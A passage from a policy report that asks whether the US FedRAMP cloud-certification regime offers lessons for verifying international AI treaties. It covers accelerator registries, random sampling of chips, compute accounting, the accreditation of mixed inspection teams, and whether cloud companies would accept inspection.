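Agencies may have read the reports without documenting it, and GAO warns that its sample can't represent all agencies. But agencies have had these problems for some time. In 2023 GAO examined four other agencies and found that none had fully carried out all six security practices it checked. By April 2026, those agencies had still not fully implemented nine of GAO's 35 recommendations.

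### The missing record of successes

These cases can't show how often the system fails. They involve only a handful of certified offerings, and they became public because a journalist obtained documents, a major breach led to an inquiry, prosecutors brought charges, or auditors chose to examine certain agencies. Other failures may still be hidden. The escort system, for example, ran for almost ten years before the public heard of it.

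Microsoft's place at the center of three of the cases is also hard to interpret. It is partly due to ProPublica having investigated the company for years. Amazon and Google declined to comment on the record about whether they use escorts, and we can infer little from that. But selective attention is probably not the whole explanation, because FedRAMP's reviewers and the Cyber Safety Review Board separately reported that other cloud companies did things that Microsoft did not.

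Successes are even harder to count than failures, because they don't lead to news stories or indictments. If an assessor finds an administrator's login page open to the internet and the provider closes it the next day, the assessor lists the weakness as corrected during testing, in a package that the public can't read. Nobody can tell whether the fix prevented an attack. Some companies may repair their systems before applying, or decide not to apply because they expect to fail.

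FedRAMP could fill part of this gap by publishing yearly totals of the weaknesses that assessors found and providers fixed, without naming the offerings. Those totals would show roughly how many weaknesses the assessments find. To estimate how many they miss, a separate team would have to retest a random sample of certified offerings and compare its findings with the original reports.

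## Adapting the three features to AI data centers

In the Microsoft cases, the reviewers lacked facts that the company had. Treaty inspectors at an AI data center would face the same problem, and a government might be helping to hide those facts. They would also have to find out how many accelerators (chips specialized for AI) a site holds and what they have been used for, whereas FedRAMP assessors check whether a cloud protects federal data.

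### What an inspection would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four parts. Verifiers would need to show that:

1. the models and outputs that a site's operator declares really came from the code, data and computing it described;
2. those models, data and code have the properties that the agreement requires, such as a passing result on a safety test;
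3. the accelerators in known data centers did no other large-scale work;
4. nobody has hidden data centers, or scattered groups of accelerators, that are large enough for a violation.

Large-scale work here means thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. FedRAMP's methods could help mainly with checking declared work and ruling out undeclared work at known sites. Judging whether a model is safe takes a different kind of test.

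Counting the accelerators is the more practical task. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to do this without new technology. Each country reports its AI data centers and the accelerators in them, a registry records where each accelerator is and who owns it, and inspectors visit to confirm that a random sample is present. Cameras can watch for removals between visits.

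In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that the high-tech alternative, chips that can securely prove their location, was at least two years away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Nvidia was developing a feature that infers a chip's location from how long it takes to answer servers at known places. The paper warns that an evader could distort those delays, so visits would still be necessary.

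It is harder to check for a forbidden training run, because a hall of accelerators looks much the same whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. One approach is "compute accounting", in which the operator explains enough of its accelerators' time that the unexplained remainder couldn't add up to a violation. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula for the amount of computing:

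Operations = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators

Suppose an agreement limits any training run to 10²⁶ operations. A site has 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and it normally achieves 40 percent of that peak. In 90 days the site can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, so it could finish a forbidden run in 29 days. If the operator can prove how it used 70 percent of the accelerator time, the other 30 percent amounts to about 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the limit.

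But this result depends on the assumed utilization. If the operator ran the unexplained 30 percent at half of peak speed, it could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and break the limit. So inspectors would have to assume the best utilization that skilled engineers could achieve. Baker and colleagues list estimating that figure as an open research problem. Inspectors would also have to add up the unexplained time across sites and quarters, because an operator could split one run among several data centers or spread it over half a year.

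### Where current proposals find their models

On-site inspection is already a standard part of treaty proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations, and six include challenge inspections, which a party can demand when it suspects a violation. Only three include re-running declared workloads to check them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labor-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring.

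Most of this work draws its precedents from arms control. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) analyzes several possible agreements and how states could verify them. It makes pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics so that its conclusions are more robust.

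FedRAMP seems to have had little or no influence on these proposals. Avellar and Grunewald drew on the IAEA, the financial industry and earlier work on AI governance, and don't mention FedRAMP. It also doesn't come up in Scher and Thiergart's chapter on locating accelerators or in Baker and colleagues' summary of their framework.

Some proposals do involve cloud companies. Avellar and Grunewald describe a "compute provisioning audit", in which a cloud company would report each large customer's computing use twice a year and support the figures with billing records and logs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that regulators could ask cloud companies to verify what their customers are running. Neither idea relies on the security assessments these companies already undergo every year, so little published work addresses whether FedRAMP's features would carry over.

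### A common list of checks

A baseline for AI data centers could be much shorter than FedRAMP's list of 322 controls for Class C, because it would cover only the facts that matter to the agreement. It might look like this:

| Subject | What the operator declares | How inspectors check it |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Every building, room, power feed and network link | Walk through the site with the plans |
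| Accelerators | Type, serial number and rack position of each one | Test random samples |
| Arrivals and removals | Deliveries, repairs and disposals | Compare shipping records with camera footage |
| Power | Expected consumption | Read sealed meters |
| Outside connections | Capacity of each link | Test the links |
| Workloads | Accelerator time used by each large job | Re-run parts of some jobs, or compare them with recorded traffic |
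| Staff | Who runs the site and its large jobs | Hold private interviews |

Inspectors could do most of this with existing equipment, except for the check on workloads. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods for checking workloads until researchers solve several hard problems.

FedRAMP's experience suggests two changes. The treaty should define the boundary, whereas a FedRAMP provider draws its own. The simplest boundary is the outer fence of the site, so that inspections cover every room inside, including those said to contain no accelerators. The treaty should also set numbers such as the sample size and the hours of notice before a visit. FedRAMP now leaves many such values to providers, which can work because an agency that finds a value too weak can choose another service. A state that thinks its rival inspects too rarely has no such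 alternative.

In FedRAMP, one government sets the requirements because it is the customer. A treaty has no such customer, so the parties would need a joint technical commission to set them. The treaty could state the limits on training and the rights of inspectors, and an annex could list the chip types and test methods that need regular updates. Scher and Thiergart define AI chips by the criteria in US export controls, which is convenient for research, but China would be unlikely to accept a list that the US Commerce Department could change on its own.

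A joint commission could also deadlock, for instance over whether a new chip counts as an accelerator. One solution is to count every new data center chip above a certain performance level as an accelerator until the commission agrees to exempt it. The side that wants an exemption then has a reason to provide technical details, and neither side gains by stalling.

The most serious problem with a fixed list is that a violator knows exactly what it has to pass. Avellar and Grunewald point to Iraq, where the IAEA at first relied heavily on routine facility inspections, which contributed to its failure to detect a secret nuclear weapons program. It then began tailoring inspections to a broad range of information about each country. The best fix for an AI baseline is similar. Inspectors would complete the fixed list at every site, but also have some unscripted time and a limited number of challenge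 inspections to follow up on odd purchases or tips from staff.

The baseline also has to protect secrets. A company could lose a valuable model if an inspector copied the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Customers, who are not parties to the treaty, may also have medical records or trade secrets on the same machines. The baseline should therefore specify the least revealing evidence for each check and forbid inspectors to demand more without a formal challenge. Inspectors can count accelerators from serial numbers and check power from a meter without seeing any code. Workloads are again the difficult part to check, and the methods that could make that check less revealing fall under the evidence that operators would supply between visits.

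### Inspectors whom rival states would accept

FedRAMP's assessors are accredited under ISO/IEC 17020, a standard that isn't specific to cloud computing. ISO (2026) defines inspection as examining items such as installations, plants or processes to see whether they meet requirements, which can come from regulations or contracts. Inspection can also cover quantity, so counting accelerators against a treaty declaration would fit this definition.

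The standard also comes with a system for recognizing accreditation across borders. National accreditation bodies evaluate one another, and those that pass sign an arrangement to accept each other's accreditations. Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the arrangement that covers inspection. ILAC lists China's accreditation body as having signed it for inspection in October 2012, and Russia's as having signed in November 2021. So rival states already share a system for judging whether inspectors are competent.

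A new organization, Global ACI, took over in January 2026. Its *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026) announced that it would continue the evaluations and honor existing accreditations. The organization is still getting established. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS (2026), attended its April meeting only as an observer because Germany was waiting for changes to the statutes before deciding whether to join.

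DAkkS also explains that the arrangement doesn't oblige anyone to accept a foreign inspection report. They are obliged to only if a country's law refers to the arrangement or the parties to a voluntary scheme agree to it by contract. An AI treaty would therefore have to state that its members accept reports from accredited inspection bodies, and for which purposes.

Governments may still refuse to recognize outside assessors when they think security is at stake. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relies on outside laboratories to test electronic devices before companies can sell them. Under a 2025 rule, *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies*, the FCC stopped recognizing laboratories that can't certify that they are free of control by "prohibited" entities. The rule also applies to the bodies that accredit laboratories, and it requires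 both groups to report every ownership stake of 5 percent or more. By the end of April 2026, the agency had denied or withdrawn recognition of 23 laboratories. That month, the FCC (2026) proposed to phase out its recognition of all laboratories in countries that have no reciprocal agreement with the United States.

These restrictions concern tests of ordinary electronic devices. A government that won't trust a rival's laboratory to test those is unlikely to let the rival's inspectors certify AI data centers just because they are accredited. Accreditation can show that a firm keeps good records and trains its staff, but not that it would resist an order from its own government. The standard's strictest grade of independence excludes firms with ownership ties to what they inspect, but the state where a private firm's staff live can still pressure the firm even if it has no such ties.

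The best fix is to use accreditation only as proof of competence and to address inspectors' loyalty separately. Each inspection team could include people from both rival states and from a third country. Every member must work for an accredited body, and each state could reject a limited number of individuals. The team would report a finding only when its members had seen the same evidence, and members who disagreed would record their reasons. A corrupt inspector could still obstruct a report but couldn't clear a site without the other members knowing.

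The FCC proposal gives some support to this approach, because the agency is willing to recognize foreign laboratories under reciprocal agreements. Reciprocity would matter even more in an AI treaty, since each side could respond to unfair treatment of its inspectors by restricting the other side's inspectors.

Accredited firms would also need to pass a practical exam for this work. FedRAMP candidates have to find faults in a simulated cloud, and treaty candidates could search a mock data hall containing a few fake servers and an unlisted rack. Fake servers are a realistic test because smugglers have allegedly used them. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number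 stickers, stood in for equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

FedRAMP's practice of letting the provider choose and pay its assessor should not carry over. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (Aarne and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a similar market for checking exported chips, in which importers would hire private auditors accredited by the US government. The government would approve each audit plan and could penalize an auditor that didn't carry it out. This is a stronger safeguard than accreditation alone, but the auditor would still depend on the company it checks. An appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers the risks of such "auditee pays" models and the alternatives.

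A treaty organization could assign teams by lot and pay them from a fee on each accelerator. Aarne and Grunewald estimate that checking whether exported chips have gone missing would cost $2.5 million a year per million chips, or $2.50 per chip. Treaty inspections would cost more because they would also cover workloads and use larger teams. Even at 100 times that rate, the fee would be $250 a year for a chip that, by the same estimate, costs about $50,000.

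Mixed teams make secrecy harder, since they bring a rival's citizens into the building. A visitor could learn a lot from the layout, the cooling equipment or the network design. Inspectors could leave their own electronics outside and use tools that both sides had examined. The photographs and raw records could stay in a sealed room at the site, so only a list of matches and mismatches would leave the building. Keeping the records there would make disputes slower to resolve, because anyone rechecking a finding would have to return to the site.

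### Evidence between visits

An AI inspection could use several items from FedRAMP's monthly packages. US export controls offer a closer precedent. Avellar and Grunewald note that foreign data centers in the Data Center Validated End User program, which allows approved sites to receive controlled chips, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

| FedRAMP item | Version for an AI data center | Does it carry over? |
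|---|---|---|
| Machine inventory | List of accelerators by serial number and position | Yes |
| Notice of significant changes | Notice of added or removed accelerators and new network links | Yes, with new thresholds |
| Proof of unchanged scanner settings | Proof that meters, cameras and logging software are unchanged | Partly |
| List of open weaknesses | List of unexplained discrepancies, with dates | Yes |
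| Escalation triggers | Discrepancies that lead to questions, a visit or a formal complaint | Yes, but much faster |
| Vulnerability scans | None | No |
| Acceptance of risk by the customer | None | No |
| Revocation of certification | None | No |

Vulnerability scans make up most of the older FedRAMP package, but they show almost nothing about what a machine is used for. An operator could install every patch on time and still run a forbidden training job. The newer FedRAMP rules would fit even worse because they have providers rate their own flaws, and an operator shouldn't decide how serious its own treaty violation is.

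Change notices would need thresholds based on computing capacity. In FedRAMP, adding capacity can count as a routine change that needs no approval. Under a treaty, the other side would want to be told about a delivery of 5,000 accelerators.

The threshold also has to allow for ordinary repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 accelerators at a US supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 accelerators would replace about 450 a year, or 38 a month. An operator could remove working chips by falsely reporting them as failed, so it should keep every failed accelerator until inspectors have seen it. With quarterly visits, it would have to store only about 113 at a time.

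Proving that settings haven't changed is harder. In an AI data center, the proof would have to show that each accelerator still runs the version of the logging software that both sides approved. A chip can sign a statement about its own software, but a state with physical access might extract the secret key that makes the signature trustworthy. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably too insecure for this. Seals and cameras on the meters are less elegant, but they are available now.

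The escalation steps would have to be much faster than FedRAMP's. Under the older process, a provider could leave several serious flaws open for 60 days before an agency had to demand a corrective action plan. The site in the earlier example could finish a forbidden training run in half that time. A treaty might use triggers like these:

- If one accelerator in a sample is missing or fake, the operator has five days to explain, and inspectors draw a second sample.
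- If meter data or an inventory is more than 24 hours late, inspectors can visit within two days.
- If the operator refuses access to a room, the treaty organization informs all member states immediately.

The last trigger matters because a violator would often rather argue about access than have the violation discovered. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, and that states could presume the refusing party is hiding something worse, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Governments would then have to decide how to respond. FedRAMP can remove a company from a government sales list, but a treaty organization has nothing similar to take away from a major power.

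All this evidence would still come from the operator, and a state could help it produce false records that agree with one another. The best defense is to collect records from different sources and make them unalterable before anyone knows which ones inspectors will examine. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes this for network traffic. The verifier captures all data entering or leaving a data center, computes a hash of it (a short code that changes if the data changes) and records the time. The operator can later be required to show that its declared workloads match the recorded traffic, and it could no longer alter the hashes to fit a false account.

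An operator could report a job's size and type under a code name that hides the customer's identity. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that cloud companies can probably use data they already collect to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Each customer would need the same code name at every cloud company, because a customer could otherwise hide the size of a large training run by splitting it among several companies.

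To test a declared job, inspectors could re-run part of it in a small data center that both sides had secured, so that the model and data never reached either government. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that such a data center would be hard to build. They also describe limiting the connections between groups of accelerators, which would reduce the need for it. For example, 128 accelerators could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry answers to users, but not the much larger flow of data that accelerators exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check the limit without seeing any code, but the operator could not use those accelerators for large training jobs that the agreement allows.

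### A random check of 299 accelerators

Suppose a site's declared list has 100,000 accelerators, but 1,000 of them (1 percent) are missing, fake or of a different type. If inspectors pick one at random, it has a 99 percent chance of matching the list. The chance that 299 random picks all match is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5 percent, so the inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one deviation.

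The size of the site hardly matters. The same 299 checks would work about as well at a site with a million accelerators, as long as 1 percent deviated. The share of deviations matters a great deal:

| Share that deviates | Number at this site | Chance that 299 checks find one | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 26% | About 3,000 |

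Random checks are therefore good at finding large diversions but often miss small ones. This may be acceptable for an agreement about large training runs, since 100 missing accelerators are only a thousandth of the site's computing power, but it would be more worrying if many sites each lost 100.

Inspectors should choose 299 different servers and check at least one accelerator in each, because a cheater would probably remove whole servers. Accelerators often sit eight to a server, so inspectors could check 304 accelerators by opening only 38 servers. But if 1 percent of the servers are fake, a sample of 38 has only a 32 percent chance of including one.

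If the sample contains no mismatches, the inspectors can conclude with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 1 percent of the listed accelerators deviate from the list. If they find one mismatch, the true share could be as high as about 1.6 percent, or 1,600 accelerators, so even one mismatch should lead to a second sample.

The operator must not be able to influence the random sample or learn it early. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors name random chips by their identifiers, usually at short notice. But if one side picks the sample, the other may suspect it of using the inspection to look at particular machines.

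Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, offer a method that neither side controls. They designed it for private datasets, but it would also suit a list of accelerators:

1. The operator computes a hash of each entry on its list, after adding a secret random number so that nobody can guess the serial number from the hash.
2. It registers the hashes with several independent servers, which fixes the list.
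3. A few seconds later, a public network of computers produces a random number that nobody could have predicted.
4. That number determines which entries the operator must reveal.

The method works if at least one of the required servers is honest and the colluding members of the random-number network are too few to control it. In a treaty, each side could run one of the servers, so each would need to trust only its own. The rules must also allow only one list per inspection. If an operator could secretly register five versions of the list and keep the one with the most favorable draw, its chance of escaping the check would rise from 5 percent to about 23 percent.

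The draw should happen once inspectors are in the building, because an operator with a day's warning could move real servers into the selected positions. The inspectors must then confirm that each accelerator works. Avellar and Grunewald recommend probing the equipment and checking the labels for signs of tampering. As a stronger but slower test, an inspector can switch on the accelerator and verify its identity using its built-in cryptographic key. If each check took 10 minutes, five pairs of inspectors could complete 299 in about 10 hours.

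Random sampling could also help catch forbidden training runs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) considers accelerators that occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The chance that a randomly chosen accelerator provides evidence is the share of accelerators that took part in the run multiplied by the chance that a participant saved a snapshot. If a forbidden run used 10 percent of a site's accelerators and 90 percent of those saved a snapshot, each check would have a 9 percent chance of finding evidence. Inspectors would need 32 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding the run. However, this assumes that the operator can't delete or fake snapshots, which would require much more secure chips or additional hardware.

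### Accelerators missing from the list

A major limit of the 299 checks is that the sample comes from the operator's own list. Suppose the site has another 20,000 accelerators in a locked hall and leaves them off the list. Inspectors could check all 100,000 listed accelerators and find nothing wrong. Karamuk and colleagues state this limit. Sampling shows the quality of the items on a list, but a separate check has to establish that the list is complete. FedRAMP's inventory checks have the same weakness.

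The best repair is for inspectors to also choose random rack positions anywhere on the site and check whether the accelerators there are on the list. In this example, one in six of the accelerators in the building is unlisted, so checking 17 at random would give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that is unlisted. This works only if inspectors can enter every room. If the site plan left out the locked hall, the sample would miss it, so inspectors would also have to compare the plan with the outside of the building and follow the power and cooling lines.

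Power meters would provide a second check. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100-type accelerators. By that measure, the declared accelerators would use about 100 megawatts and the hidden ones another 20. The operator could hide the extra 20 megawatts by running all 120,000 accelerators at five-sixths of normal power, but then the declared accelerators would have done less work than the operator claimed. Inspectors could discover this by re-running a few declared jobs and comparing how much computing they required with the operator's claims.

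Manufacturers' records would provide a third check, which the operator doesn't control. If a chip maker had shipped 120,000 accelerators to the site and the operator listed only 100,000, the operator would have to explain where the other 20,000 went. Smuggled chips would not appear in those records under the site's name, so this check depends on how well the agreement tracks chips from the factory onward.

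### Undeclared sites

FedRAMP examines only services whose providers apply, and it was not designed to search for data centers. A treaty would need satellites, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and chip tracking to look for what *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls "dark compute".

Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to become unworkable before the other parts of verification if smaller and smaller sites become capable of a violation. They think satellites can reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips from the few factories that make them, because a data center is easier to hide than the production of its chips.

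## Whether FedRAMP shows that cloud companies would accept treaty inspection

A treaty organization would struggle to inspect AI data centers if the companies that own them fought every visit. FedRAMP suggests an argument that they wouldn't:

1. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already let outside assessors test their clouds, and they regularly supply new evidence.
2. Treaty inspectors would need similar access.
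3. The companies' reasons for accepting FedRAMP would also apply to a treaty.
4. Therefore, they would probably accept treaty inspection.

"Accept" could mean that a company volunteers for inspection, as it does for FedRAMP, or only that it obeys a law its government passes to carry out the treaty. Treaties bind states, so Congress could require inspections even if companies such as Amazon objected. Those companies could still lobby against the treaty and, once it was in force, do only what the law required. In the GCC High case, FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams for years and never got an adequate set, although Microsoft kept taking part in the review.

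### What the companies disclose now

The hyperscalers share detailed evidence, but few people see it. The public can't read the security packages, and under the January 2025 playbook, providers store the packages for High offerings themselves. Most of the hyperscalers' main clouds are High offerings, so much of the evidence about them stays on systems the companies control.

The evidence is also limited to how well a provider protects federal data. It does not cover how many accelerators a site has or which models customers train on them. Amazon has therefore never had to decide whether to give an assessor that information, and its FedRAMP record is a poor guide to what it would decide.

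FedRAMP is some evidence that cloud companies would accept treaty inspection. They already admit outside assessors, have staff who know how to host them, and have evidently found ways to let them examine a live cloud without serious disruption. But accepting treaty inspection would mean disclosing different facts, to different people, than they do under FedRAMP.

### How treaty access would differ

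| | FedRAMP assessor | Treaty inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector | The provider | The treaty organization, perhaps by lot |
| Who receives the findings | The provider, FedRAMP and US agencies | An organization that answers to all member states |
| Foreign ties | The assessor declares them to GSA | Every team includes foreigners |
| Subject | Protection of federal data | Number and use of accelerators |
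| Area covered | A boundary that the provider draws | Every room on the site |
| Result of refusing | Loss of a certification | Possible finding of a treaty violation |

The right-hand column describes the kind of strict inspection that rival states would probably want. A weaker treaty could let each country use its own inspectors, which would be much closer to FedRAMP, but the other side would have little reason to believe the results.

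For a company, the biggest difference between FedRAMP assessment and treaty inspection is confidentiality. A FedRAMP assessor that leaked a client's secrets could lose its whole business, so its interests mostly match the client's, but an inspector from a rival state might be rewarded at home for the same leak. Inspectors could use sealed rooms and shared equipment to limit what they learn, but a company would have to trust those measures before it had seen them work.

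Congress also regards foreign influence over assessors as a risk and so requires them to declare foreign interests, whereas a mixed team would deliberately include foreign officials. FedRAMP is therefore better evidence that cloud companies will admit people the US government trusts than that they will admit anyone else.

According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), international verification could cover where computing resources are and whether developers use them to train or run models. The brief lists human audits as one method and notes that they require "some access and trust". In FedRAMP, much of that trust comes from a shared legal system. A provider can sue an assessor that breaks its contract, but it probably could not sue a foreign government.

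European regulation is a closer precedent for giving evidence to foreign officials. CIO Dive reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires technical documentation for review by EU officials. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's safety and security practices fit that code and a California law. So at least one large American developer is willing to follow a foreign authority's disclosure rules, presumably because it wants European customers. But handing over documents is much easier than admitting inspectors to a building, and the EU is not the United States' main rival in AI.

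A treaty would also need Chinese operators to admit inspectors. The behavior of three American companies toward their own government is hardly evidence of whether those operators would agree.

### Sales and costs

Companies join FedRAMP mainly to sell to the government. The value of this incentive to the hyperscalers is hard to estimate because they don't seem to publish their federal cloud sales separately. The number of agency authorizations is only a rough substitute, since each one might cover anything from a small experiment to a system for a whole department.

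A vendor can sometimes win a contract before it is certified, which weakens the incentive at the bidding stage. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, Edwards reported, the vendor must still submit security documentation after the award, so it can only delay that work.

The cost of certification is even less clear. By law, GSA must regularly review what independent assessments cost. But providers hire assessors under private contracts, so FedRAMP has "no insight into these costs", according to its *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs*. On 13 January 2026, FedRAMP proposed that providers and assessors report these costs.

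Thirty commenters sent 48 comments. They mainly complained that reporting costs would be a burden with no bearing on the security of cloud services. Many also argued that assessments vary too much in scope for prices to be comparable, and some warned that companies might deliberately obscure or falsify their figures. FedRAMP agreed that the requirement was unreasonable and dropped the proposal on 18 February in notice NTC-0002, *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026). It now has to review costs using the limited information that is already public, so any precise figure for what a hyperscaler pays is doubtful.

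A week later, FedRAMP (2026) also dropped a plan to collect and publish the prices of cloud services, assessors and advisers on the Marketplace. Nearly all the companies that commented had concerns about the plan, although nearly all the agencies, which are the customers, liked it.

Providers have also complained about the original certification process, which they and others considered too slow and too demanding, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process*. A final decision could take almost two years, and GCC High's took more than four.

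Still, the companies haven't won every argument. FedRAMP says public comments usually don't change the purpose of a proposal, and names the cost reports as an exception. It made the new vulnerability rules mandatory six months early, even though some companies said they lacked the resources to fix dangerous flaws within days. FedRAMP may have treated the two differently because fixing flaws is plainly part of protecting federal data, while prices are a business secret with a weaker link to security.

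Treaty inspectors would ask for business information, including deliveries of accelerators and how much computing time large customers use. If companies resisted telling their own government what they pay an auditor, they would probably resist telling an international body how fast they are expanding. This comparison is only suggestive, because NTC-0002 doesn't identify the commenters, and the hyperscalers may not have been among those who objected most.

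### A rough calculation

A company that is free to refuse will probably accept inspection if refusing would cost it more than taking part. Taking part has a direct cost, and it also carries some risk of a leak. In symbols, the company accepts if

B > C + pV

where B is the yearly profit it would lose by refusing, C is the yearly cost of taking part, p is the yearly chance of a serious leak, and V is the damage from one.

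Suppose that a serious leak would cost a company $10 billion, and that the yearly chance of one is 0.1 percent under FedRAMP and 1 percent under a treaty. Suppose also that the company owns 100,000 accelerators and pays an inspection fee of $250 a year for each, the generous figure used earlier. The other numbers are invented for illustration:

| Millions of dollars a year | FedRAMP | Treaty with no penalty for refusing | Treaty under which refusal blocks new chips |
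|---|---|---|---|
| Profit lost by refusing (B) | 300 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Cost of taking part (C) | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Expected loss from leaks (pV) | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Net gain from accepting | 270 | −125 | 875 |

The same company would accept FedRAMP, refuse a treaty that had no penalty, and accept a treaty that controlled its supply of chips. It would lose $25 million a year under the treaty with no penalty even if there were no chance of a leak. It would accept the treaty that controlled its chips unless the chance of a serious leak reached almost 10 percent a year.

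Cloud companies accept FedRAMP assessments because a customer requires them, but a treaty organization would buy nothing from them. This is the main weakness in the argument from FedRAMP. The companies would need another reason to accept inspection, such as a penalty or a benefit they expect from the treaty itself.

### What the companies have said

Some AI developers do see a benefit. In June 2026, Anthropic published a post by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, calling for a way for leading developers and governments to slow or pause frontier AI development together (Quartz 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the most relevant condition: well-resourced labs in several countries would have to agree to stop, and each must be able to "verify that the others have actually stopped".

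At the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the statement's wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

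The prisoner's dilemma in that headline gives developers a reason to want inspection that they don't have under FedRAMP. Suppose two labs would both prefer to slow down together, but neither will do it on trust because each fears falling behind if it slows down alone. If inspectors could show each lab that the other had slowed down, both could do so, though each would have to open its own sites to inspection. For a company in this position, B in the formula includes the value of being able to check its rivals.

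However, the signatories didn't ask any company to slow down now, and calling for tools is a much weaker commitment than agreeing to an inspection visit. A company risks little by supporting inspection on the condition that every competitor accepts it too, when nobody expects that to happen soon.

The developers' other proposals are mostly about audits of models. Amodei wants independent auditors to have effective veto power, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The same article quoted an analyst who suspected that a market leader was asking for rules that suited it. OpenAI has called for "independent verification" to help replace a system in which the labs largely set their own rules. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* adds that governments need to see how AI capabilities are developing to judge whether they need international coordination.

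The blueprint includes third-party audits and a "procurement gate", which would presumably make government purchases depend on meeting the requirements, much as FedRAMP does. A commentary in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that these measures have prerequisites that OpenAI didn't state. In any case, an auditor can test a model for dangerous abilities without learning how many accelerators its developer uses.

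The most concrete commitment so far is the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed it. Under the accord, each company would set up internal controls, hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work, and have a board committee review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism.

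On 3 December, the White House published dates for these steps. The six companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. As in FedRAMP, each company hires its own auditor.

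Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the accord. Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos represented them at the lunch where the other executives agreed to it, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*. The accord is about the safety of models, so not signing it doesn't show that the two companies would keep inspectors out of their data centers. But public statements by either company for or against international inspection of AI computing are hard to find.

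That gap matters because Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing from cloud companies. A developer can promise to let inspectors verify a pause, but the cloud company that owns the data center has to let them in. The cloud company's interests may also differ from the developer's. A treaty that limited training would help a cautious developer by restraining its rivals, but the main effect on a cloud company might be that its customers rented fewer accelerators.

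Google is the most informative case because it develops leading models and owns large data centers. It signed the accord, and in June 2026 the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, joined Amodei in proposing an alliance to set rules for AI. They proposed it at a lunch during the G7 summit, which led to no binding result (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). The United States would lead the alliance, so Google's support doesn't imply that the company would admit Chinese inspectors.

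### Falling costs and outside pressure

Defenders of the argument from FedRAMP can reply that inspection costs less with practice, because a provider that has built software to list its machines can produce the next list at little extra cost. Google has kept adding services to its certification, which suggests that each addition is not a serious burden.

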